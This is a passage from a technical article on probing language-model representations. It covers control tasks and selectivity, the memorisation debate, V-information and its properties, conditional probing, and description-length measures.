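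The results for dependency edges were less clear-cut. A bilinear probe, which scores a pair of words by multiplying their coordinates together with learned weights, reached 89.0% on the real task and 82.4% on the control, for a selectivity of 6.6. (The paper's running text gives 16.7, the figure with dropout.) The probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3% and 93.0%, so its selectivity was negative. The probe with two hidden layers had the highest real accuracy, 93.9%, but a selectivity of only 1.9. Hewitt and Liang accept that a bilinear probe cannot extract some of ELMo's syntactic information, and that a researcher might therefore prefer a less selective probe. They give no rule for weighing accuracy against selectivity.

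### Which layer is better at parts of speech?

Several earlier studies found that probes tag parts of speech more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second. Hewitt and Liang confirmed this, but found that selectivity was higher for the second layer. They also tested an untrained network that took ELMo's context-free word vectors as input. The control accuracies below follow from the other two figures.

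| Representation | Linear: real | Linear: control | Linear: selectivity | One hidden layer: real | One hidden layer: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 | 97.1 | 1.6 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 97.3 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 | 97.0 | 8.8 |

Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from layer 1, which is closer to the input, and that probes use it to help predict the real tags. Layer 1's lead of 0.6 points might then come from better access to the words rather than a better representation of parts of speech. With the hidden-layer probe, the untrained network does as well as layer 2. Word identity is much harder to read from layer 2 than from the untrained network, so the probe on layer 2 must be relying on something else. Equal accuracy therefore doesn't show that training taught layer 2 nothing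 about parts of speech.

This hypothesis is reasonable, but the figures do not establish it. The linear probe is less accurate on layer 2 than on layer 1 at both tasks, by 0.6 points on the real task and 6.0 on the control task, so selectivity rises only because accuracy on the control task falls. Whether this favours layer 2 depends on how much of the probe's success on layer 1 came from word identity. The reversal also does not hold for the bilinear probe on dependency edges, where selectivity was slightly higher on layer 1 (6.7) than on layer 2 (6.2).

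### Selectivity is not a quantity of information

Selectivity is a property of a probe and a representation together. The two-bit example from the first section shows how little it depends on mutual information. Representation A contains the bits X1 and X2, B contains X1 xor X2 and X2, and both have 1 bit of information about the label X1. Suppose the four possible pairs are four word types, and each gets a random label of 0 or 1. A linear probe can fit fourteen of the sixteen possible labelings exactly and gets three of the four points right in the other two, so its average control accuracy is 96.9%. This is the same for A and B because they occupy the same four points.

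On the real label, the best line scores 100% on A and 75% on B, so its selectivity is 3.1 on A and −21.9 on B. A network with two hidden units extracts the full 1 bit of information from both representations, but it can fit all sixteen labellings as accurately as the real label, so its selectivity is 0 on both. Selectivity therefore takes three different values even though both representations carry the same information about the label.

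The same thing happens with real data as probes improve. A probe good enough to solve both tasks completely would have almost no selectivity, however much the representation contained. Accuracy also doesn't measure how confident a probe is in its answers. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, later measured the same ELMo tasks in bits. Hewitt and Liang compare probes to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials, and do not present selectivity as an amount of information.

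### The dispute over memorisation

Pimentel and colleagues agree that probing needs a baseline, but they object that control tasks do not resemble language. Many real words are ambiguous, whereas a control task would make "love" always a noun or always a verb. A defender can reply that the control task differs from language on purpose, to isolate the shortcut from a word to its usual tag. The results of Pimentel and colleagues on eleven languages suggest that this shortcut supplies most of the information about part of speech. However, a control task based on word types would not detect shortcuts that depend on context, such as guessing a noun whenever the previous word is "the".

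They also point out that a look-up table with no learned parameters solves the control task as well as anything can. It returns the tag that a word had in training, or the most frequent tag if the word is new. If 3% of the words in a test set were new and the most frequent tag were wrong for 85% of them, the table would score 1 − 0.03 × 0.85, or about 97.5%. Hewitt and Liang had already described nearly the same upper limit. The table, however, takes the word itself as input, while the probe takes only a vector from which the word has to be identified. The linear probe's score of 71.2% is well below the table's because that probe is poor at identifying words from ELMo's vectors and storing their tags.

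The third and most serious objection is that choosing probes for their selectivity means choosing probes that are bad at memorising. Pimentel and colleagues ask why anyone should penalise that, since memorising words is part of learning a language. The best reply uses Zhu and Rudzicz's distinction between the original model learning the task and the probe learning it. A language model may have learned from its training text that "dog" is used as a noun, and its vectors may reflect this. Or the probe may have learned it from the labelled examples, in which case the vectors needed only to identify the word. Pimentel and colleagues could still answer that word identity is real information about part of speech, and that the representation supplied it. That is correct if the question is how much information the vectors contain, but Hewitt and Liang were asking whether the model had already organised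 its vectors by part of speech.

The two sides draw opposite conclusions from the same errors. The hidden-layer probe often mistook singular proper nouns ending in "s", such as "Systems" in a company's name, for plural ones, and the linear probe made this mistake less often. Hewitt and Liang hypothesize that the more expressive probe detected "ends like a plural" and "is a proper noun" separately and combined them itself. Pimentel and colleagues reply that the hidden-layer probe makes fewer errors overall, so a researcher who relies on the linear probe is more likely to be misled about what ELMo encodes. They allow that a difference that appears only with a linear probe may mean that information is more accessible in one representation than in another. Accessibility was close to what Hewitt and Liang cared about, so the disagreement here is mainly about what probing is for.

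### Control tasks in bits

Zhu and Rudzicz rewrote the control task in terms of cross-entropy, so that they could compare it with the control functions of Pimentel and colleagues. Write C for the random label, and KL_C and KL_T for the KL divergences of the probes on the control task and the real task. A probe's cross-entropy is the label's entropy, minus the label's mutual information with R, plus the KL divergence. Subtracting the real task's cross-entropy from the control task's therefore gives

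I(T;R) + [H(C) − H(T)] − I(C;R) + KL_C − KL_T

Zhu and Rudzicz assume that the random labels are independent of the representation, which makes I(C;R) a constant. The bracket is also constant, so the comparison measures I(T;R) with the same kind of error as the estimated gain from a control function. They conclude that the two methods are equivalent when the randomisation is perfect.

The independence assumption does not fit Hewitt and Liang's design. Once someone has drawn the tags, each word fixes its own tag, so a vector that identifies the word also determines C. If C and R really were independent, no probe could beat guesswork on new sentences, yet the linear probe got 71.2%. For vectors that identify the word, I(C;R) equals H(C), and the control task's cross-entropy is just KL_C. The difference between the two tasks then becomes

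KL_C − KL_T − H(T|R)

The error keeps the same form, because H(C) is also a constant. But Zhu and Rudzicz also treat KL_C as an irrelevant term that depends only on how the labels were randomised. In Hewitt and Liang's design, KL_C measures how poorly the probe memorises the labels, and it changes with both the probe and the representation.

### A probe that failed the control task

Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) later encountered this dependence on the representation in *Probing via Prompting*, which replaced the separate probe with a prompt. They gave GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI language model, a sentence followed by the word to be tagged. They kept GPT-2's weights fixed and trained 200 extra vectors to place in front of the text so that the model's next output would be the right tag. They ran this prompting probe and two ordinary probes on the trained model and on a copy with random weights.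 Always choosing the most common label would score 12.6% on the real task and 6.6% on the control.

| GPT-2 | Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | Prompting | 94.28 | 74.48 | 19.80 |
| Trained | Hidden-layer network | 94.01 | 69.58 | 24.43 |
| Trained | Logistic regression | 89.56 | 48.75 | 40.81 |
| Random weights | Prompting | 13.14 | 7.66 | 5.48 |
| Random weights | Hidden-layer network | 47.89 | 45.71 | 2.18 |
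| Random weights | Logistic regression | 38.84 | 35.76 | 3.08 |

On the random model, the prompting probe did barely better than always choosing the most common tag, while the other two probes learned a good deal. Li and colleagues took this as evidence that the prompting probe learns little on its own. But the control task suggested the opposite. The prompting probe scored 74.48% on it with the trained model, which made it the least selective of the three.

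Li and colleagues traced the conflict to the assumption that only the probe can be responsible for success on a control task. If that were true, control accuracy should not depend on which representation the probe is given. But when they replaced GPT-2's trained weights with random ones, control accuracy fell for all three probes, from 74.48% to 7.66% for the prompting probe. The random tags could not have been in GPT-2 already, but the trained model makes words much easier to tell apart and their tags easier to memorise, so high control accuracy is partly due to the representation.

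The comparison with random weights is not decisive either. The prompt works by steering the model's own layers, so it may fail on a random network because there is nothing useful to steer, even if the prompt is capable of memorising. Li and colleagues themselves suggest that the noise in a random model may prevent the prompt from learning.

### Controls for particular shortcuts

Recent studies also apply random labels to properties other than parts of speech. In *Where meaning lives*, Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026) used linear regression to predict 58 features of words, such as how concrete or emotional people find them, from each layer of ten language models. They measured R², the share of the variation in a feature that the regression explains. As a control, they shuffled each feature's values among the words and subtracted the R² for the shuffled values from the R² for the original ones.

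They tested each regression on words it had not seen in training, so memorising the training words could not raise its score. The control scores were all negative, between −0.58 and −0.01, so the control regressions did worse than predicting the average. Selectivity is the real score minus the control score, so a layer can gain selectivity because its regression overfits the shuffled values more badly. This control therefore measures overfitting, whereas Hewitt and Liang's measures how well a probe memorises words. In the encoder models, which read a text in both directions, the last fifth of the layers contained 29.66% of the best layers by raw R² but only 7.41% by selectivity.

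Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, studied two language models that write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before answering a question. They copied an internal state from the chain into a second run, in which the model had to answer at once. They labelled the state "recovering" if the second run gave the correct answer and "failed" otherwise, then trained linear probes to predict this label from the state alone. They designed their controls around the possibility that a probe might just estimate a state's position, since states from early in a chain succeed more often.

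Their "origin" control follows Hewitt and Liang but assigns random labels by position instead of by word type, so all states at one position get the same label. Their "within-position" control shuffles the true labels among states at the same position, so each position keeps its real success rate but the labels no longer match individual states. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen recovering state above a randomly chosen failed one, where 0.5 is chance.

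| Model | Real labels | Origin control | Within-position control |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.615 | 0.552 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.796 | 0.599 | 0.532 |

These are averages over 25 tasks. The real probe beat the within-position control in all 50 combinations of task and model, so position alone can't explain its performance. This control avoids the objection that random labels look nothing like the real task, because it preserves the real relation between position and success. But it rules out only position as an explanation, and a probe could still use something else that varies from state to state.

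### Floors and ceilings

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, replaces the random labels altogether. The researcher keeps the real label and asks how well a few simple features of the input predict it. The best R² possible from those features is the floor. The best R² possible from the full input is the ceiling, which no probe can exceed on average, because the representation is computed from the input. The gap between them is the headroom, and the normalised score is the share of it that the probe recovers:

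(probe's R² − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

In one test, Garg trained small networks to combine the results of several studies into a single estimate. A probe predicted the total weight the studies deserved, which depends partly on a hidden variance that the network has to infer. When the data changed, the probe's R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the network retained about the same share of the available information about the target. The new data contained less of that information, so the ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47, while the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09. The probe covered 78% of the gap between floor and ceiling before the change and 82% after it.

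Garg then computed floors for four well-known claims about language models from descriptions of their inputs. One study had predicted the coordinates of places from a model's internal states. For places around the world, short letter sequences from the names already give an R² of 0.61, but the published probes close 63–77% of the gap between that floor and a perfect score. For places in New York City, the floor is 0.33, and the published scores of 0.22 and 0.36 are no better than the text allows. Probes that read a user's age, gender, education or social status from a chatbot's states scored 94–98%, while a classifier given only the words of the conversation scored 92–98%. The people in these role-played conversations had been written to reveal these attributes, so the result leaves open whether the model represents them. Probes for the truth of a statement, trained on comparisons of numbers,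 judged Spanish–English translations with 97% accuracy, where the floor was at chance.

A score below the floor does not show that information is missing. The remaining claim is about a network trained on the moves of Othello, a board game in which discs change colour. A linear probe read the colour of each square with 74% accuracy, below the floor of 80% set by knowing who placed each disc, so its normalised score is −0.30. With the labels "mine" and "theirs" instead of "black" and "white", a linear probe reached 99%, against a floor of 81%. The first probe failed on information that the network held in another form, as the logistic regression did on representation B.

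The result also depends on which simple features the researcher chooses. Garg recommends naming them before looking at any probe scores and, where there is no obvious choice, reporting several floors from progressively richer features. Conditional probing, an earlier method, also measures what a representation adds to a baseline, but it has no ceiling. For most of the published claims, nobody knows the true ceiling, so Garg sets it to 1, which can only make the probes look worse. An estimated floor that is too low makes them look better, because the representation then gets credit for information that was already easy to read from the input.

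## The case for limiting the observer: V-information

Xu and colleagues include the probe's limits in the definition of information, whereas control tasks and floors change only what researchers compare the probe's score with. Under their definition, the researcher states which predictors an observer may use, then measures how much the representation helps the best of them. When a logistic regression gains nothing from representation B, Pimentel and colleagues would blame the probe. Xu and colleagues would say that B provides 0 bits to an observer who has only logistic regressions and 1 bit to an observer with unlimited computation, and that both values are correct.

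### The definitions

A predictor f takes a representation r and returns a probability for each label t, written f[r](t). It can also take a null input ∅, which stands for having no representation, and return f[∅](t). A predictive family V is the set of predictors the observer may use, such as all logistic regressions on two coordinates or all networks with one hidden layer of ten units.

The V-entropy of the label is the lowest average loss that the observer can reach without the representation. The conditional V-entropy is the lowest average loss with it:

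H_V(T) = inf E[−log₂ f[∅](T)]

H_V(T|R) = inf E[−log₂ f[R](T)]

Both infima run over all f in V. An infimum is the lowest value that members of V can get arbitrarily close to, whether or not any of them reaches it. V-information is the difference between the two:

I_V(R→T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T|R)

In the two-bit example, if V is the set of logistic regressions, the label T has a V-entropy of 1 bit. Its conditional V-entropy is 0 given A and 1 bit given B, so I_V(A→T) = 1 bit and I_V(B→T) = 0.

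Xu and colleagues require a predictive family V to satisfy "optional ignorance", which means that if some member of V outputs a distribution P for some input, V must also contain a predictor that outputs P for every input, including the null one. The observer can therefore always ignore the representation. Most machine-learning models meet this condition, because setting the weights on the input to zero leaves a constant prediction.

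A logistic regression without an intercept cannot make the same prediction for all inputs unless that prediction is one half, because its score is w·r. Suppose the label is 1 in 80% of cases, and r is +1 or −1 with equal chance and is independent of the label. Suppose also that the observer may choose any probability when the input is null. Without r, the observer predicts 0.8 and has an average log loss of 0.72 bits per label. With r, the two possible scores are w and −w, so the best choice is w = 0, which gives a loss of 1 bit. The V-information would be −0.28 bits, which would wrongly imply that seeing an irrelevant number reduces what the observer knows about the label.

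The opposite fault is also possible. If the null prediction were fixed at one half and r were always 1, the observer could set w to 1.39, predict 0.8 every time, and appear to gain 0.28 bits from a constant. Xu and colleagues show that either fault can arise when a family lacks optional ignorance.

### Mutual information and variance explained as special cases

A probe's cross-entropy exceeds H(T|R) by its average KL divergence, and the best predictor in V is the one with the smallest divergence, so

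H_V(T|R) = H(T|R) + the smallest average KL divergence in V

If V contains every possible predictor, one of them outputs the true probabilities p(t|r), so the divergence is zero. The same holds for the null input, where the best predictor outputs the label frequencies. Both V-entropies then equal the corresponding Shannon entropies, so V-information equals mutual information.

Now suppose that V is limited but can still match the label frequencies, as a logistic regression with an intercept can. Then H_V(T) = H(T), and

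I_V(R→T) = I(T;R) − the smallest average KL divergence in V

Pimentel and colleagues treat the whole divergence as error and try to eliminate it. Here, only the part that better training within V could remove counts as error. The rest is information in the representation that this observer cannot use.

Xu and colleagues also recover variance explained, the usual score for a linear regression. Let the label be a number, and let each predictor output a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with a fixed variance of ½, centred on a linear function φ(r). The function needs an intercept, or the family would lack optional ignorance. With natural logarithms, which give information in nats (1 nat is 1.44 bits), the loss on a label t is

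−ln f[r](t) = (t − φ(r))² + ½ ln π

The smallest average loss without R is therefore the label's variance plus a constant. With R, it is the variance left over after the best linear regression, plus the same constant. The constants cancel, and

I_V(R→T) = R² × Var(T)

where R² is the share of the variance that the regression explains. The R² scores that Tikhomirova and Wulff computed for features of words are therefore estimates of V-information in this family, divided by the feature's variance.

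With this family, V-information can differ greatly from mutual information. Suppose T has a variance of 100, R and T are jointly Gaussian, and R explains half the variance. The V-information is 50 nats, whereas the mutual information is 0.35 nats. If T is recorded in units ten times as large, its variance falls to 1 and the V-information to 0.5 nats, while the mutual information stays the same. *Data Checklist* (2024), which uses V-information to test datasets, describes usable information as smaller than mutual information because real model families are limited. That holds for families that can match the distribution of the labels. Predictors with a fixed variance cannot match it, so their uncertainty without R is inflated, and V-information counts the reduction in this inflated uncertainty as information from R.

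The same example shows that a more capable observer can have less V-information. Enlarging V never raises either V-entropy, because the infimum is taken over more predictors. Going from the fixed-variance family to all predictors lowers H_V(T) from 100.57 to 3.72 nats and H_V(T|R) from 50.57 to 3.38. The first falls further, so their difference, the V-information, drops from 50 to 0.35. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021) state in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* that the larger family has at least as much V-information if both families can model the label distribution, because H_V(T) is then the same for both.

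### What the measure keeps and what it gives up

V-information is never negative because an observer with R can do at least as well as one without it. Optional ignorance ensures that V contains a predictor that, whatever r it receives, outputs the same probabilities as the best predictor without R.

V-information is also zero when R and T are independent. In that case, the average loss of a predictor f is the loss from always predicting f[r], averaged over the values r of R. At least one of these constant predictions does no worse than the average, and by optional ignorance the observer could have made it without seeing R.

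V-information is not symmetric, which is why its notation has an arrow. In the two-bit example, B gives a linear classifier no information about the label. But a linear classifier with four outputs, one for each value of B, can use the label to predict B. B is equally likely to be (0, 0) or (1, 1) when the label is 0, and (1, 0) or (0, 1) when it is 1, and the classifier can approximate both distributions arbitrarily closely. The V-information is therefore 1 bit from the label to B and 0 from B to the label, whereas mutual information is 1 bit in both directions. Xu and colleagues give an example from cryptography, which assumes that some functions are easy to compute and very hard to reverse. An observer limited to fast programs could predict such a function's output from its input but not its input from its output.

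In Shannon's theory, the entropy of a pair of variables is the entropy of the first plus the conditional entropy of the second given the first. This rule also fails to hold in general for V-information. Xu and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest that the rule might hold for some mathematically simple families of predictors.

### How computation creates usable information

The data processing inequality also fails for V-information, and Xu and colleagues count this in the measure's favour. Let X be an encrypted message and Y something a reader wants to know about it, such as whether it orders an attack. Let V be a family of language-processing functions that classify ordinary text but cannot break the code, and let t be the decryption algorithm. Then

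I_V(t(X)→Y) > I_V(X→Y) ≈ 0

Decryption has created information that this observer can use, but the mutual information stays the same because decryption is invertible. *Data Checklist* states that such cases do not violate the data processing inequality, since the computation only makes existing information more usable, while Xu and colleagues write of a violation. The two accounts agree on the facts, because the inequality is a theorem about mutual information and the corresponding statement about V-information is false.

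The result depends on V excluding decryption. An observer who could apply t and then any member of the original family would gain nothing from receiving the message already decrypted. Similarly, a network layer raises V-information only for an observer who could not have computed that layer itself.

In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) use this to answer the theorem that BERT cannot add to a sentence's mutual information with its syntax. They accept the theorem, but where Pimentel and colleagues had concluded that looking for syntax in BERT's vectors makes no sense, they conclude that probing was never meant to estimate mutual information. They imagine a representation that assigns each sentence its own whole number. These numbers have the same mutual information with any property of the sentence as BERT's vectors do, but only BERT has processed the sentence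 in a useful way.

Xu and colleagues tested the idea on short videos of two moving handwritten digits. When the motion is deterministic, every pair of frames has the same mutual information, so mutual information can't be used to put the frames in order. They then limited the observer to a particular image-predicting network. The network predicts nearby frames more easily, so V-information is higher between them. Using V-information, their algorithm recovered the order of frames fewer than nine steps apart in the deterministic videos, and the order of all twenty frames in videos whose motion was partly random.

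### A summary can score higher than its source

Decryption is reversible, but V-information can also rise when a computation discards part of the representation. For example, B has two coordinates, B1 = X1 xor X2 and B2 = X2. Compressing B to the single bit S = B1 xor B2 leaves X1, which is the label, and permanently discards X2.

| | Entropy | Mutual information with the label | Linear V-information about the label |
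|---|---|---|---|
| B | 2 bits | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| S | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The share of a source's information that a summary retains can exceed 100% when measured with V-information, whereas the data processing inequality limits it to 100% for mutual information. For B and S, the share would be 1 divided by 0. It becomes finite if B is given a third coordinate that equals the label 89% of the time and errs at random. A logistic regression on the three coordinates can use only the third, which provides 0.5 bits about the label. S still provides 1 bit, so the share is 200%.

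Ethayarajh and colleagues give the same warning about real data. Using BERT fine-tuned on the task as the observer, they measured how much usable information online posts contain about whether each post is hate speech, merely offensive or neither. The full text gave 0.724 bits. Removing everything except 50 potentially offensive words left 0.490 bits, about two-thirds as much. But they caution against treating 0.724 bits as an upper bound, since some other transformation of the text might make the information easier to use and give a higher figure.

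The ceiling in Garg's normalised score comes from the best possible predictor, so a limited observer cannot exceed it. But when researchers estimate that ceiling with limited predictors, the estimate can be too low, and an observer could then exceed it. Garg acknowledges that a low estimate inflates the share a probe appears to recover.

### Which re-encodings count as no change

Mutual information ignores every invertible re-encoding. V-information ignores only some of them, and V determines which. Let g be a function from representations to representations. Write V∘g for the set of predictors that first apply g and then a member of V, leaving the null input as it was. If V∘g is the same set as V, then g does not change the V-information. The proof is one line, with each infimum taken over the set named beside it:

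H_V(T|g(R)) = inf over V of E[−log₂ f[g(R)](T)] = inf over V∘g of E[−log₂ h[R](T)] = inf over V of E[−log₂ h[R](T)] = H_V(T|R)

The second step renames "g followed by f" as h, and the third uses the assumption that the two sets are the same. H_V(T) does not involve R, so the two V-informations are equal.

If V∘g is only a part of V, the third expression is an infimum over a smaller set, so I_V(g(R)→T) is at most I_V(R→T). V-information therefore obeys a data processing inequality, but only for computations the observer could already have built into a predictor. An unlimited observer can build in any computation, which gives Shannon's inequality.

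For a linear probe, let g(r) = Mr + a, where M is an invertible matrix and a is a fixed vector. The probe's score after re-encoding is

w·(Mr + a) + c = (Mᵀw)·r + (w·a + c)

which is again a linear score in r. Because M is invertible, a suitable w produces any desired weights on r, and c can then produce any desired intercept. So V∘g = V, and linear V-information does not change when someone rotates, stretches or reversibly mixes the coordinates of a representation. It does change between A and B, since no linear map performs an xor.

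Other families are unaffected by different changes. Small decision trees, for example, apply a fixed number of tests such as "is the third coordinate above 0.5?". Cubing every coordinate makes no difference to them, because a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.125. Rotating the coordinates can make a large difference, because a test on one coordinate becomes a test on a mixture of several. Linear probes are unaffected by rotation but can be affected by cubing, so a researcher who picks them has decided that rotation leaves the contents of a representation unchanged and that cubing may not.

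Hewitt and colleagues regard the choice of V as a hypothesis about how the model encodes a property. For example, high linear V-information about part of speech supports the hypothesis that the model encodes parts of speech linearly. They don't say which family is correct, and critics can object that any choice is arbitrary. The choice is at least explicit, as is the list of re-encodings that go with it.

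In practice, many researchers also penalise or cap a linear probe's weights, and then the invariance no longer holds exactly. If every coordinate is divided by 100, a probe can normally compensate by multiplying its weights by 100, but it can't do so once those weights have reached their cap.

### Estimating V-information from a sample

The definitions use averages over the true distribution, while researchers have only a sample. Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the resulting error. Fit the best predictors in V to a sample of N examples, with and without the representation, and take the difference between their average losses on that sample. Assume that no predictor's log-probability ever lies outside the range from −L to L. Then, for any δ below 0.5, the estimate differs from the true V-information by at most

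4 × (Rademacher complexity of V) + 2L √(2 ln(1/δ) / N)

with probability at least 1 − 2δ. To obtain the Rademacher complexity, one attaches a random plus or minus sign to each example, finds the member of V whose log-probabilities match the signs best, and averages the quality of that match over many draws. A family that can fit arbitrary signs has high complexity. The kind of probe that scores well on Hewitt and Liang's control task therefore comes with a weaker guarantee.

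Xu and colleagues work out the bound for linear predictors that output a Gaussian distribution with variance 1. They limit the overall size of the probe's weights to 1, the length of each representation to k_x and the length of each target vector to k_y. With M = (k_x + k_y)² + ln 2π, the error is at most

(M / √(4N)) × (1 + 4 √(2 ln(1/δ)))

Suppose that both lengths are at most 1, N is 10,000 and δ is 0.05. Then M = 4 + 1.84 = 5.84, and the first factor is 5.84/200 = 0.0292. The square root is 2.45, so the bracket is 10.8, and the error is at most 0.315 nats with probability at least 90%. The true guarantee is probably a little weaker, because adding up the steps of the published proof gives 4 instead of 1 for the first term in the bracket, which raises the bound to 0.40 nats.

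An error of 0.3 or 0.4 nats is large for this problem, because the true value must lie between 0 and 0.5 nats. V-information in this family is half the variance that the regression explains, and target vectors no longer than 1 have a total variance of at most 1. The bound is proportional to 1/√N, so a million examples would reduce it to between 0.03 and 0.04 nats. The bound describes the worst case, and the actual error may be far smaller.

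The form of the guarantee matters more than these numbers because the bound does not depend on how many coordinates the representation has. It is the same for 10 coordinates as for 10,000, provided the lengths stay within their limits. By contrast, Xu and colleagues prove that the variance of one neural estimator of mutual information grows at least exponentially with the true mutual information.

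The theorem also assumes that training finds the best predictor in V for the sample. For logistic regression, standard methods can get as close to that predictor as desired. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (Frey and Ethayarajh, 2026) points out that nobody can guarantee this when V consists of large language models. If training on the representation doesn't find the best predictor, the researcher will underestimate V-information, much as they would underestimate mutual information by using a weak probe.

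### Hiding an attribute from one kind of observer

Some researchers try to remove information from a representation. For instance, to stop a lending program from using gender, they train an encoder whose output should not reveal it. A common method is to train the encoder against an adversary, a second model that tries to predict the sensitive attribute from the encoder's output. Xu and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions, several methods of this kind minimise the V-information that the output carries about the attribute, where V is the family of models the adversary is drawn from.

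The theory gives no reason to expect features with little V-information for one family to have little for another. Xu and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice on three datasets from fairness research, in which the sensitive attribute was gender, age or a combination of the two. They trained encoders against three kinds of adversary and then attacked each encoder's output with all three. One kind predicted the attribute from nearby training examples, and the other two were small neural networks with two and three layers.

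An attacker usually extracted the least from features trained against its own kind. In one case, features trained against the adversary that relies on nearby examples looked evenly mixed when plotted, but a two-layer network still predicted the attribute from them with an AUROC of 0.857, where chance is 0.5.

Mutual information is therefore the better measure for guaranteeing that information is absent, because when mutual information is zero, V-information is zero for every family. V-information can be zero for one family and positive for another, as representation B shows.

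### What a representation adds to a baseline

In the eleven-language experiment, six of BERT's gains over fastText were negative, and under mutual information these could only be estimation errors. Hewitt and colleagues point out that the difference between two probes' scores estimates a difference between two V-informations, which can be negative. FastText's vectors may be easier for a limited probe to use than BERT's.

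Subtraction is still a misleading measure of what a representation adds. Hewitt and colleagues imagine a representation that encodes a word's part of speech only when the word itself does not determine it. Few words are ambiguous, so this representation would score well below a plain word vector. Its estimated gain would therefore be negative, even though it supplies exactly the information the word vector lacks.

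They therefore define conditional V-information. With K for the baseline that the observer already has,

I_V(R→T|K) = H_V(T|K) − H_V(T|K,R)

To estimate conditional V-information, a researcher trains one probe on the baseline with the representation, and another on the baseline with a vector of zeros. The estimate is the second probe's cross-entropy minus the first's. Hewitt and colleagues extend optional ignorance so that the observer can disregard any of the inputs separately, which ensures that the true value is never negative. In the two-bit example, subtracting A's linear V-information from B's gives −1 bit, but an observer who already has A gains 0 bits from B.

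With mutual information, the two methods agree whenever the baseline is a function of the representation. A linear observer may be unable to compute that function, so the probe has to receive the baseline directly.

Hewitt and colleagues used this to test the earlier suspicion that probes predict parts of speech better from ELMo's layer 1 than from layer 2 because word identity is easier to read from layer 1. They used linear probes, with ELMo's context-free word vectors as the baseline. When they subtracted the baseline's information, layer 1 had 0.20 bits and layer 2 had 0.16. When they conditioned on the baseline instead, the figures were 0.22 and 0.20. The gap halved, which supports the suspicion, but layer 1 still came out ahead. Layer 2's higher selectivity therefore did not mean that it contained more usable information about parts of speech.

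Differences this small call for caution. True conditional V-information cannot be lower than the figure from subtraction, because an observer with both inputs could ignore the baseline. But Hewitt and colleagues report 0.17 bits by conditioning and 0.18 by subtraction for sentiment on layer 1, so rounding or estimation error can move these figures by about 0.01 bits.

They also studied RoBERTa, a later relative of BERT with twelve layers above its input layer. Subtraction suggested that information about parts of speech fades in the later layers. Conditioning on the input layer showed that the information that fades is what the input layer had already supplied, and that the rest lasts much deeper into the network. Conditioning also reduced the differences between layers for dependency labels, but it changed nothing for named entities and sentiment.

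Conditional V-information is an absolute amount, so it also falls when the data contain less information to recover. Garg measured the same kind of gain, in R² instead of bits, for the networks that combine the results of several studies. When the data changed, the gain from adding the network's internal state to a linear probe fell from 0.58 to 0.31. The headroom, also estimated with linear probes, fell from 0.62 to 0.33. The network recovered about 95% of the headroom both before and after the change, so the smaller gain doesn't by itself indicate damage to the representation.

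### Usable information in a single example

V-information is an average over a dataset. Ethayarajh and colleagues break it down into a value for each example, which they call pointwise V-information:

PVI(r→t) = log₂ g′[r](t) − log₂ g[∅](t)

Here g′ is the best predictor in V with the representation, and g is the best without it. In their experiments the input is a text, and they fine-tune the same language model twice, once on the texts with their labels and once on the labels with an empty text. An example's value is the number of bits by which seeing the text raises the log-probability of the correct label. The average of these values over the distribution is the V-information.

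The value for a single example can be negative even though the average cannot. One dataset, made of sentences that linguists marked as grammatical or ungrammatical, labels "Cynthia chewed." as ungrammatical. With BERT as the observer, this example has a value of −3.51 bits, which means that seeing the sentence reduced BERT's probability for the official label to about one eleventh of what it was without the sentence. Ethayarajh and colleagues think the label may be wrong, since "chew" does not always need an object, and they suggest using very low values to look for labelling errors. A correct label that the model finds hard can also produce a low value, so someone still has to read the examples.

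Each value depends on both V and the distribution the example came from. "That was great!" would have different values in film reviews and restaurant reviews, because the fine-tuned predictors would differ. For the same reason, Ethayarajh and colleagues warn that the average over a subset of the data is not the V-information of that subset. If every example in the subset had the same label, its V-information would be zero, because a predictor trained on it could get the label right without the text.

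Frey and Ethayarajh used pointwise values to compare human and machine observers of the same texts. They studied more than six million product listings on Etsy and measured how much a listing's text reveals about whether an AI agent would select the product. When the observer was a language model, this information increased by 0.143 bits after the release of ChatGPT, over 40% of the largest possible increase. In a separate study with people, the information that humans could use about their own choices changed little or not at all.

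## The case for counting effort: description length

V-information allows an observer to use any predictor in V without penalty, and none outside it. A linear rule that a probe could find from thirty labelled words therefore counts the same as one that requires thirty thousand. Voita and Titov instead treat probing as the task of sending a dataset's labels in as few bits as possible, and they count the bits needed to convey both the predictor and the labels.

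### Alice, Bob and the cost of a predictor

Alice has n representations r₁, …, rₙ and their labels t₁, …, tₙ. Bob has only the representations. Suppose the two have already agreed on a predictor q, which gives every possible label a probability. Alice can then send all the labels in

L = −Σ log₂ q(tᵢ|rᵢ)

bits, give or take one bit for the whole sequence. The sum is n times the probe's cross-entropy on these labels, so training a probe to lower its cross-entropy is the same as training it to compress them. Nobody can send a fraction of a binary digit, but *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (2026) notes that arithmetic coding, which turns a whole sequence into one long codeword, comes close to the ideal total.

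The formula assumes that Bob already has q, but he doesn't if Alice trained it on the labels she wants to send. A probe large enough to memorise every label would bring L almost to zero, but Bob could decode nothing until Alice had sent him the probe, with the memorised labels in its weights. The description length is therefore the number of bits needed to send the predictor plus the number needed to send the labels given the predictor. Pimentel and colleagues guard against memorisation by scoring probes on new examples. Description length allows a probe to memorise labels, but counts the bits needed to send what it has memorised.

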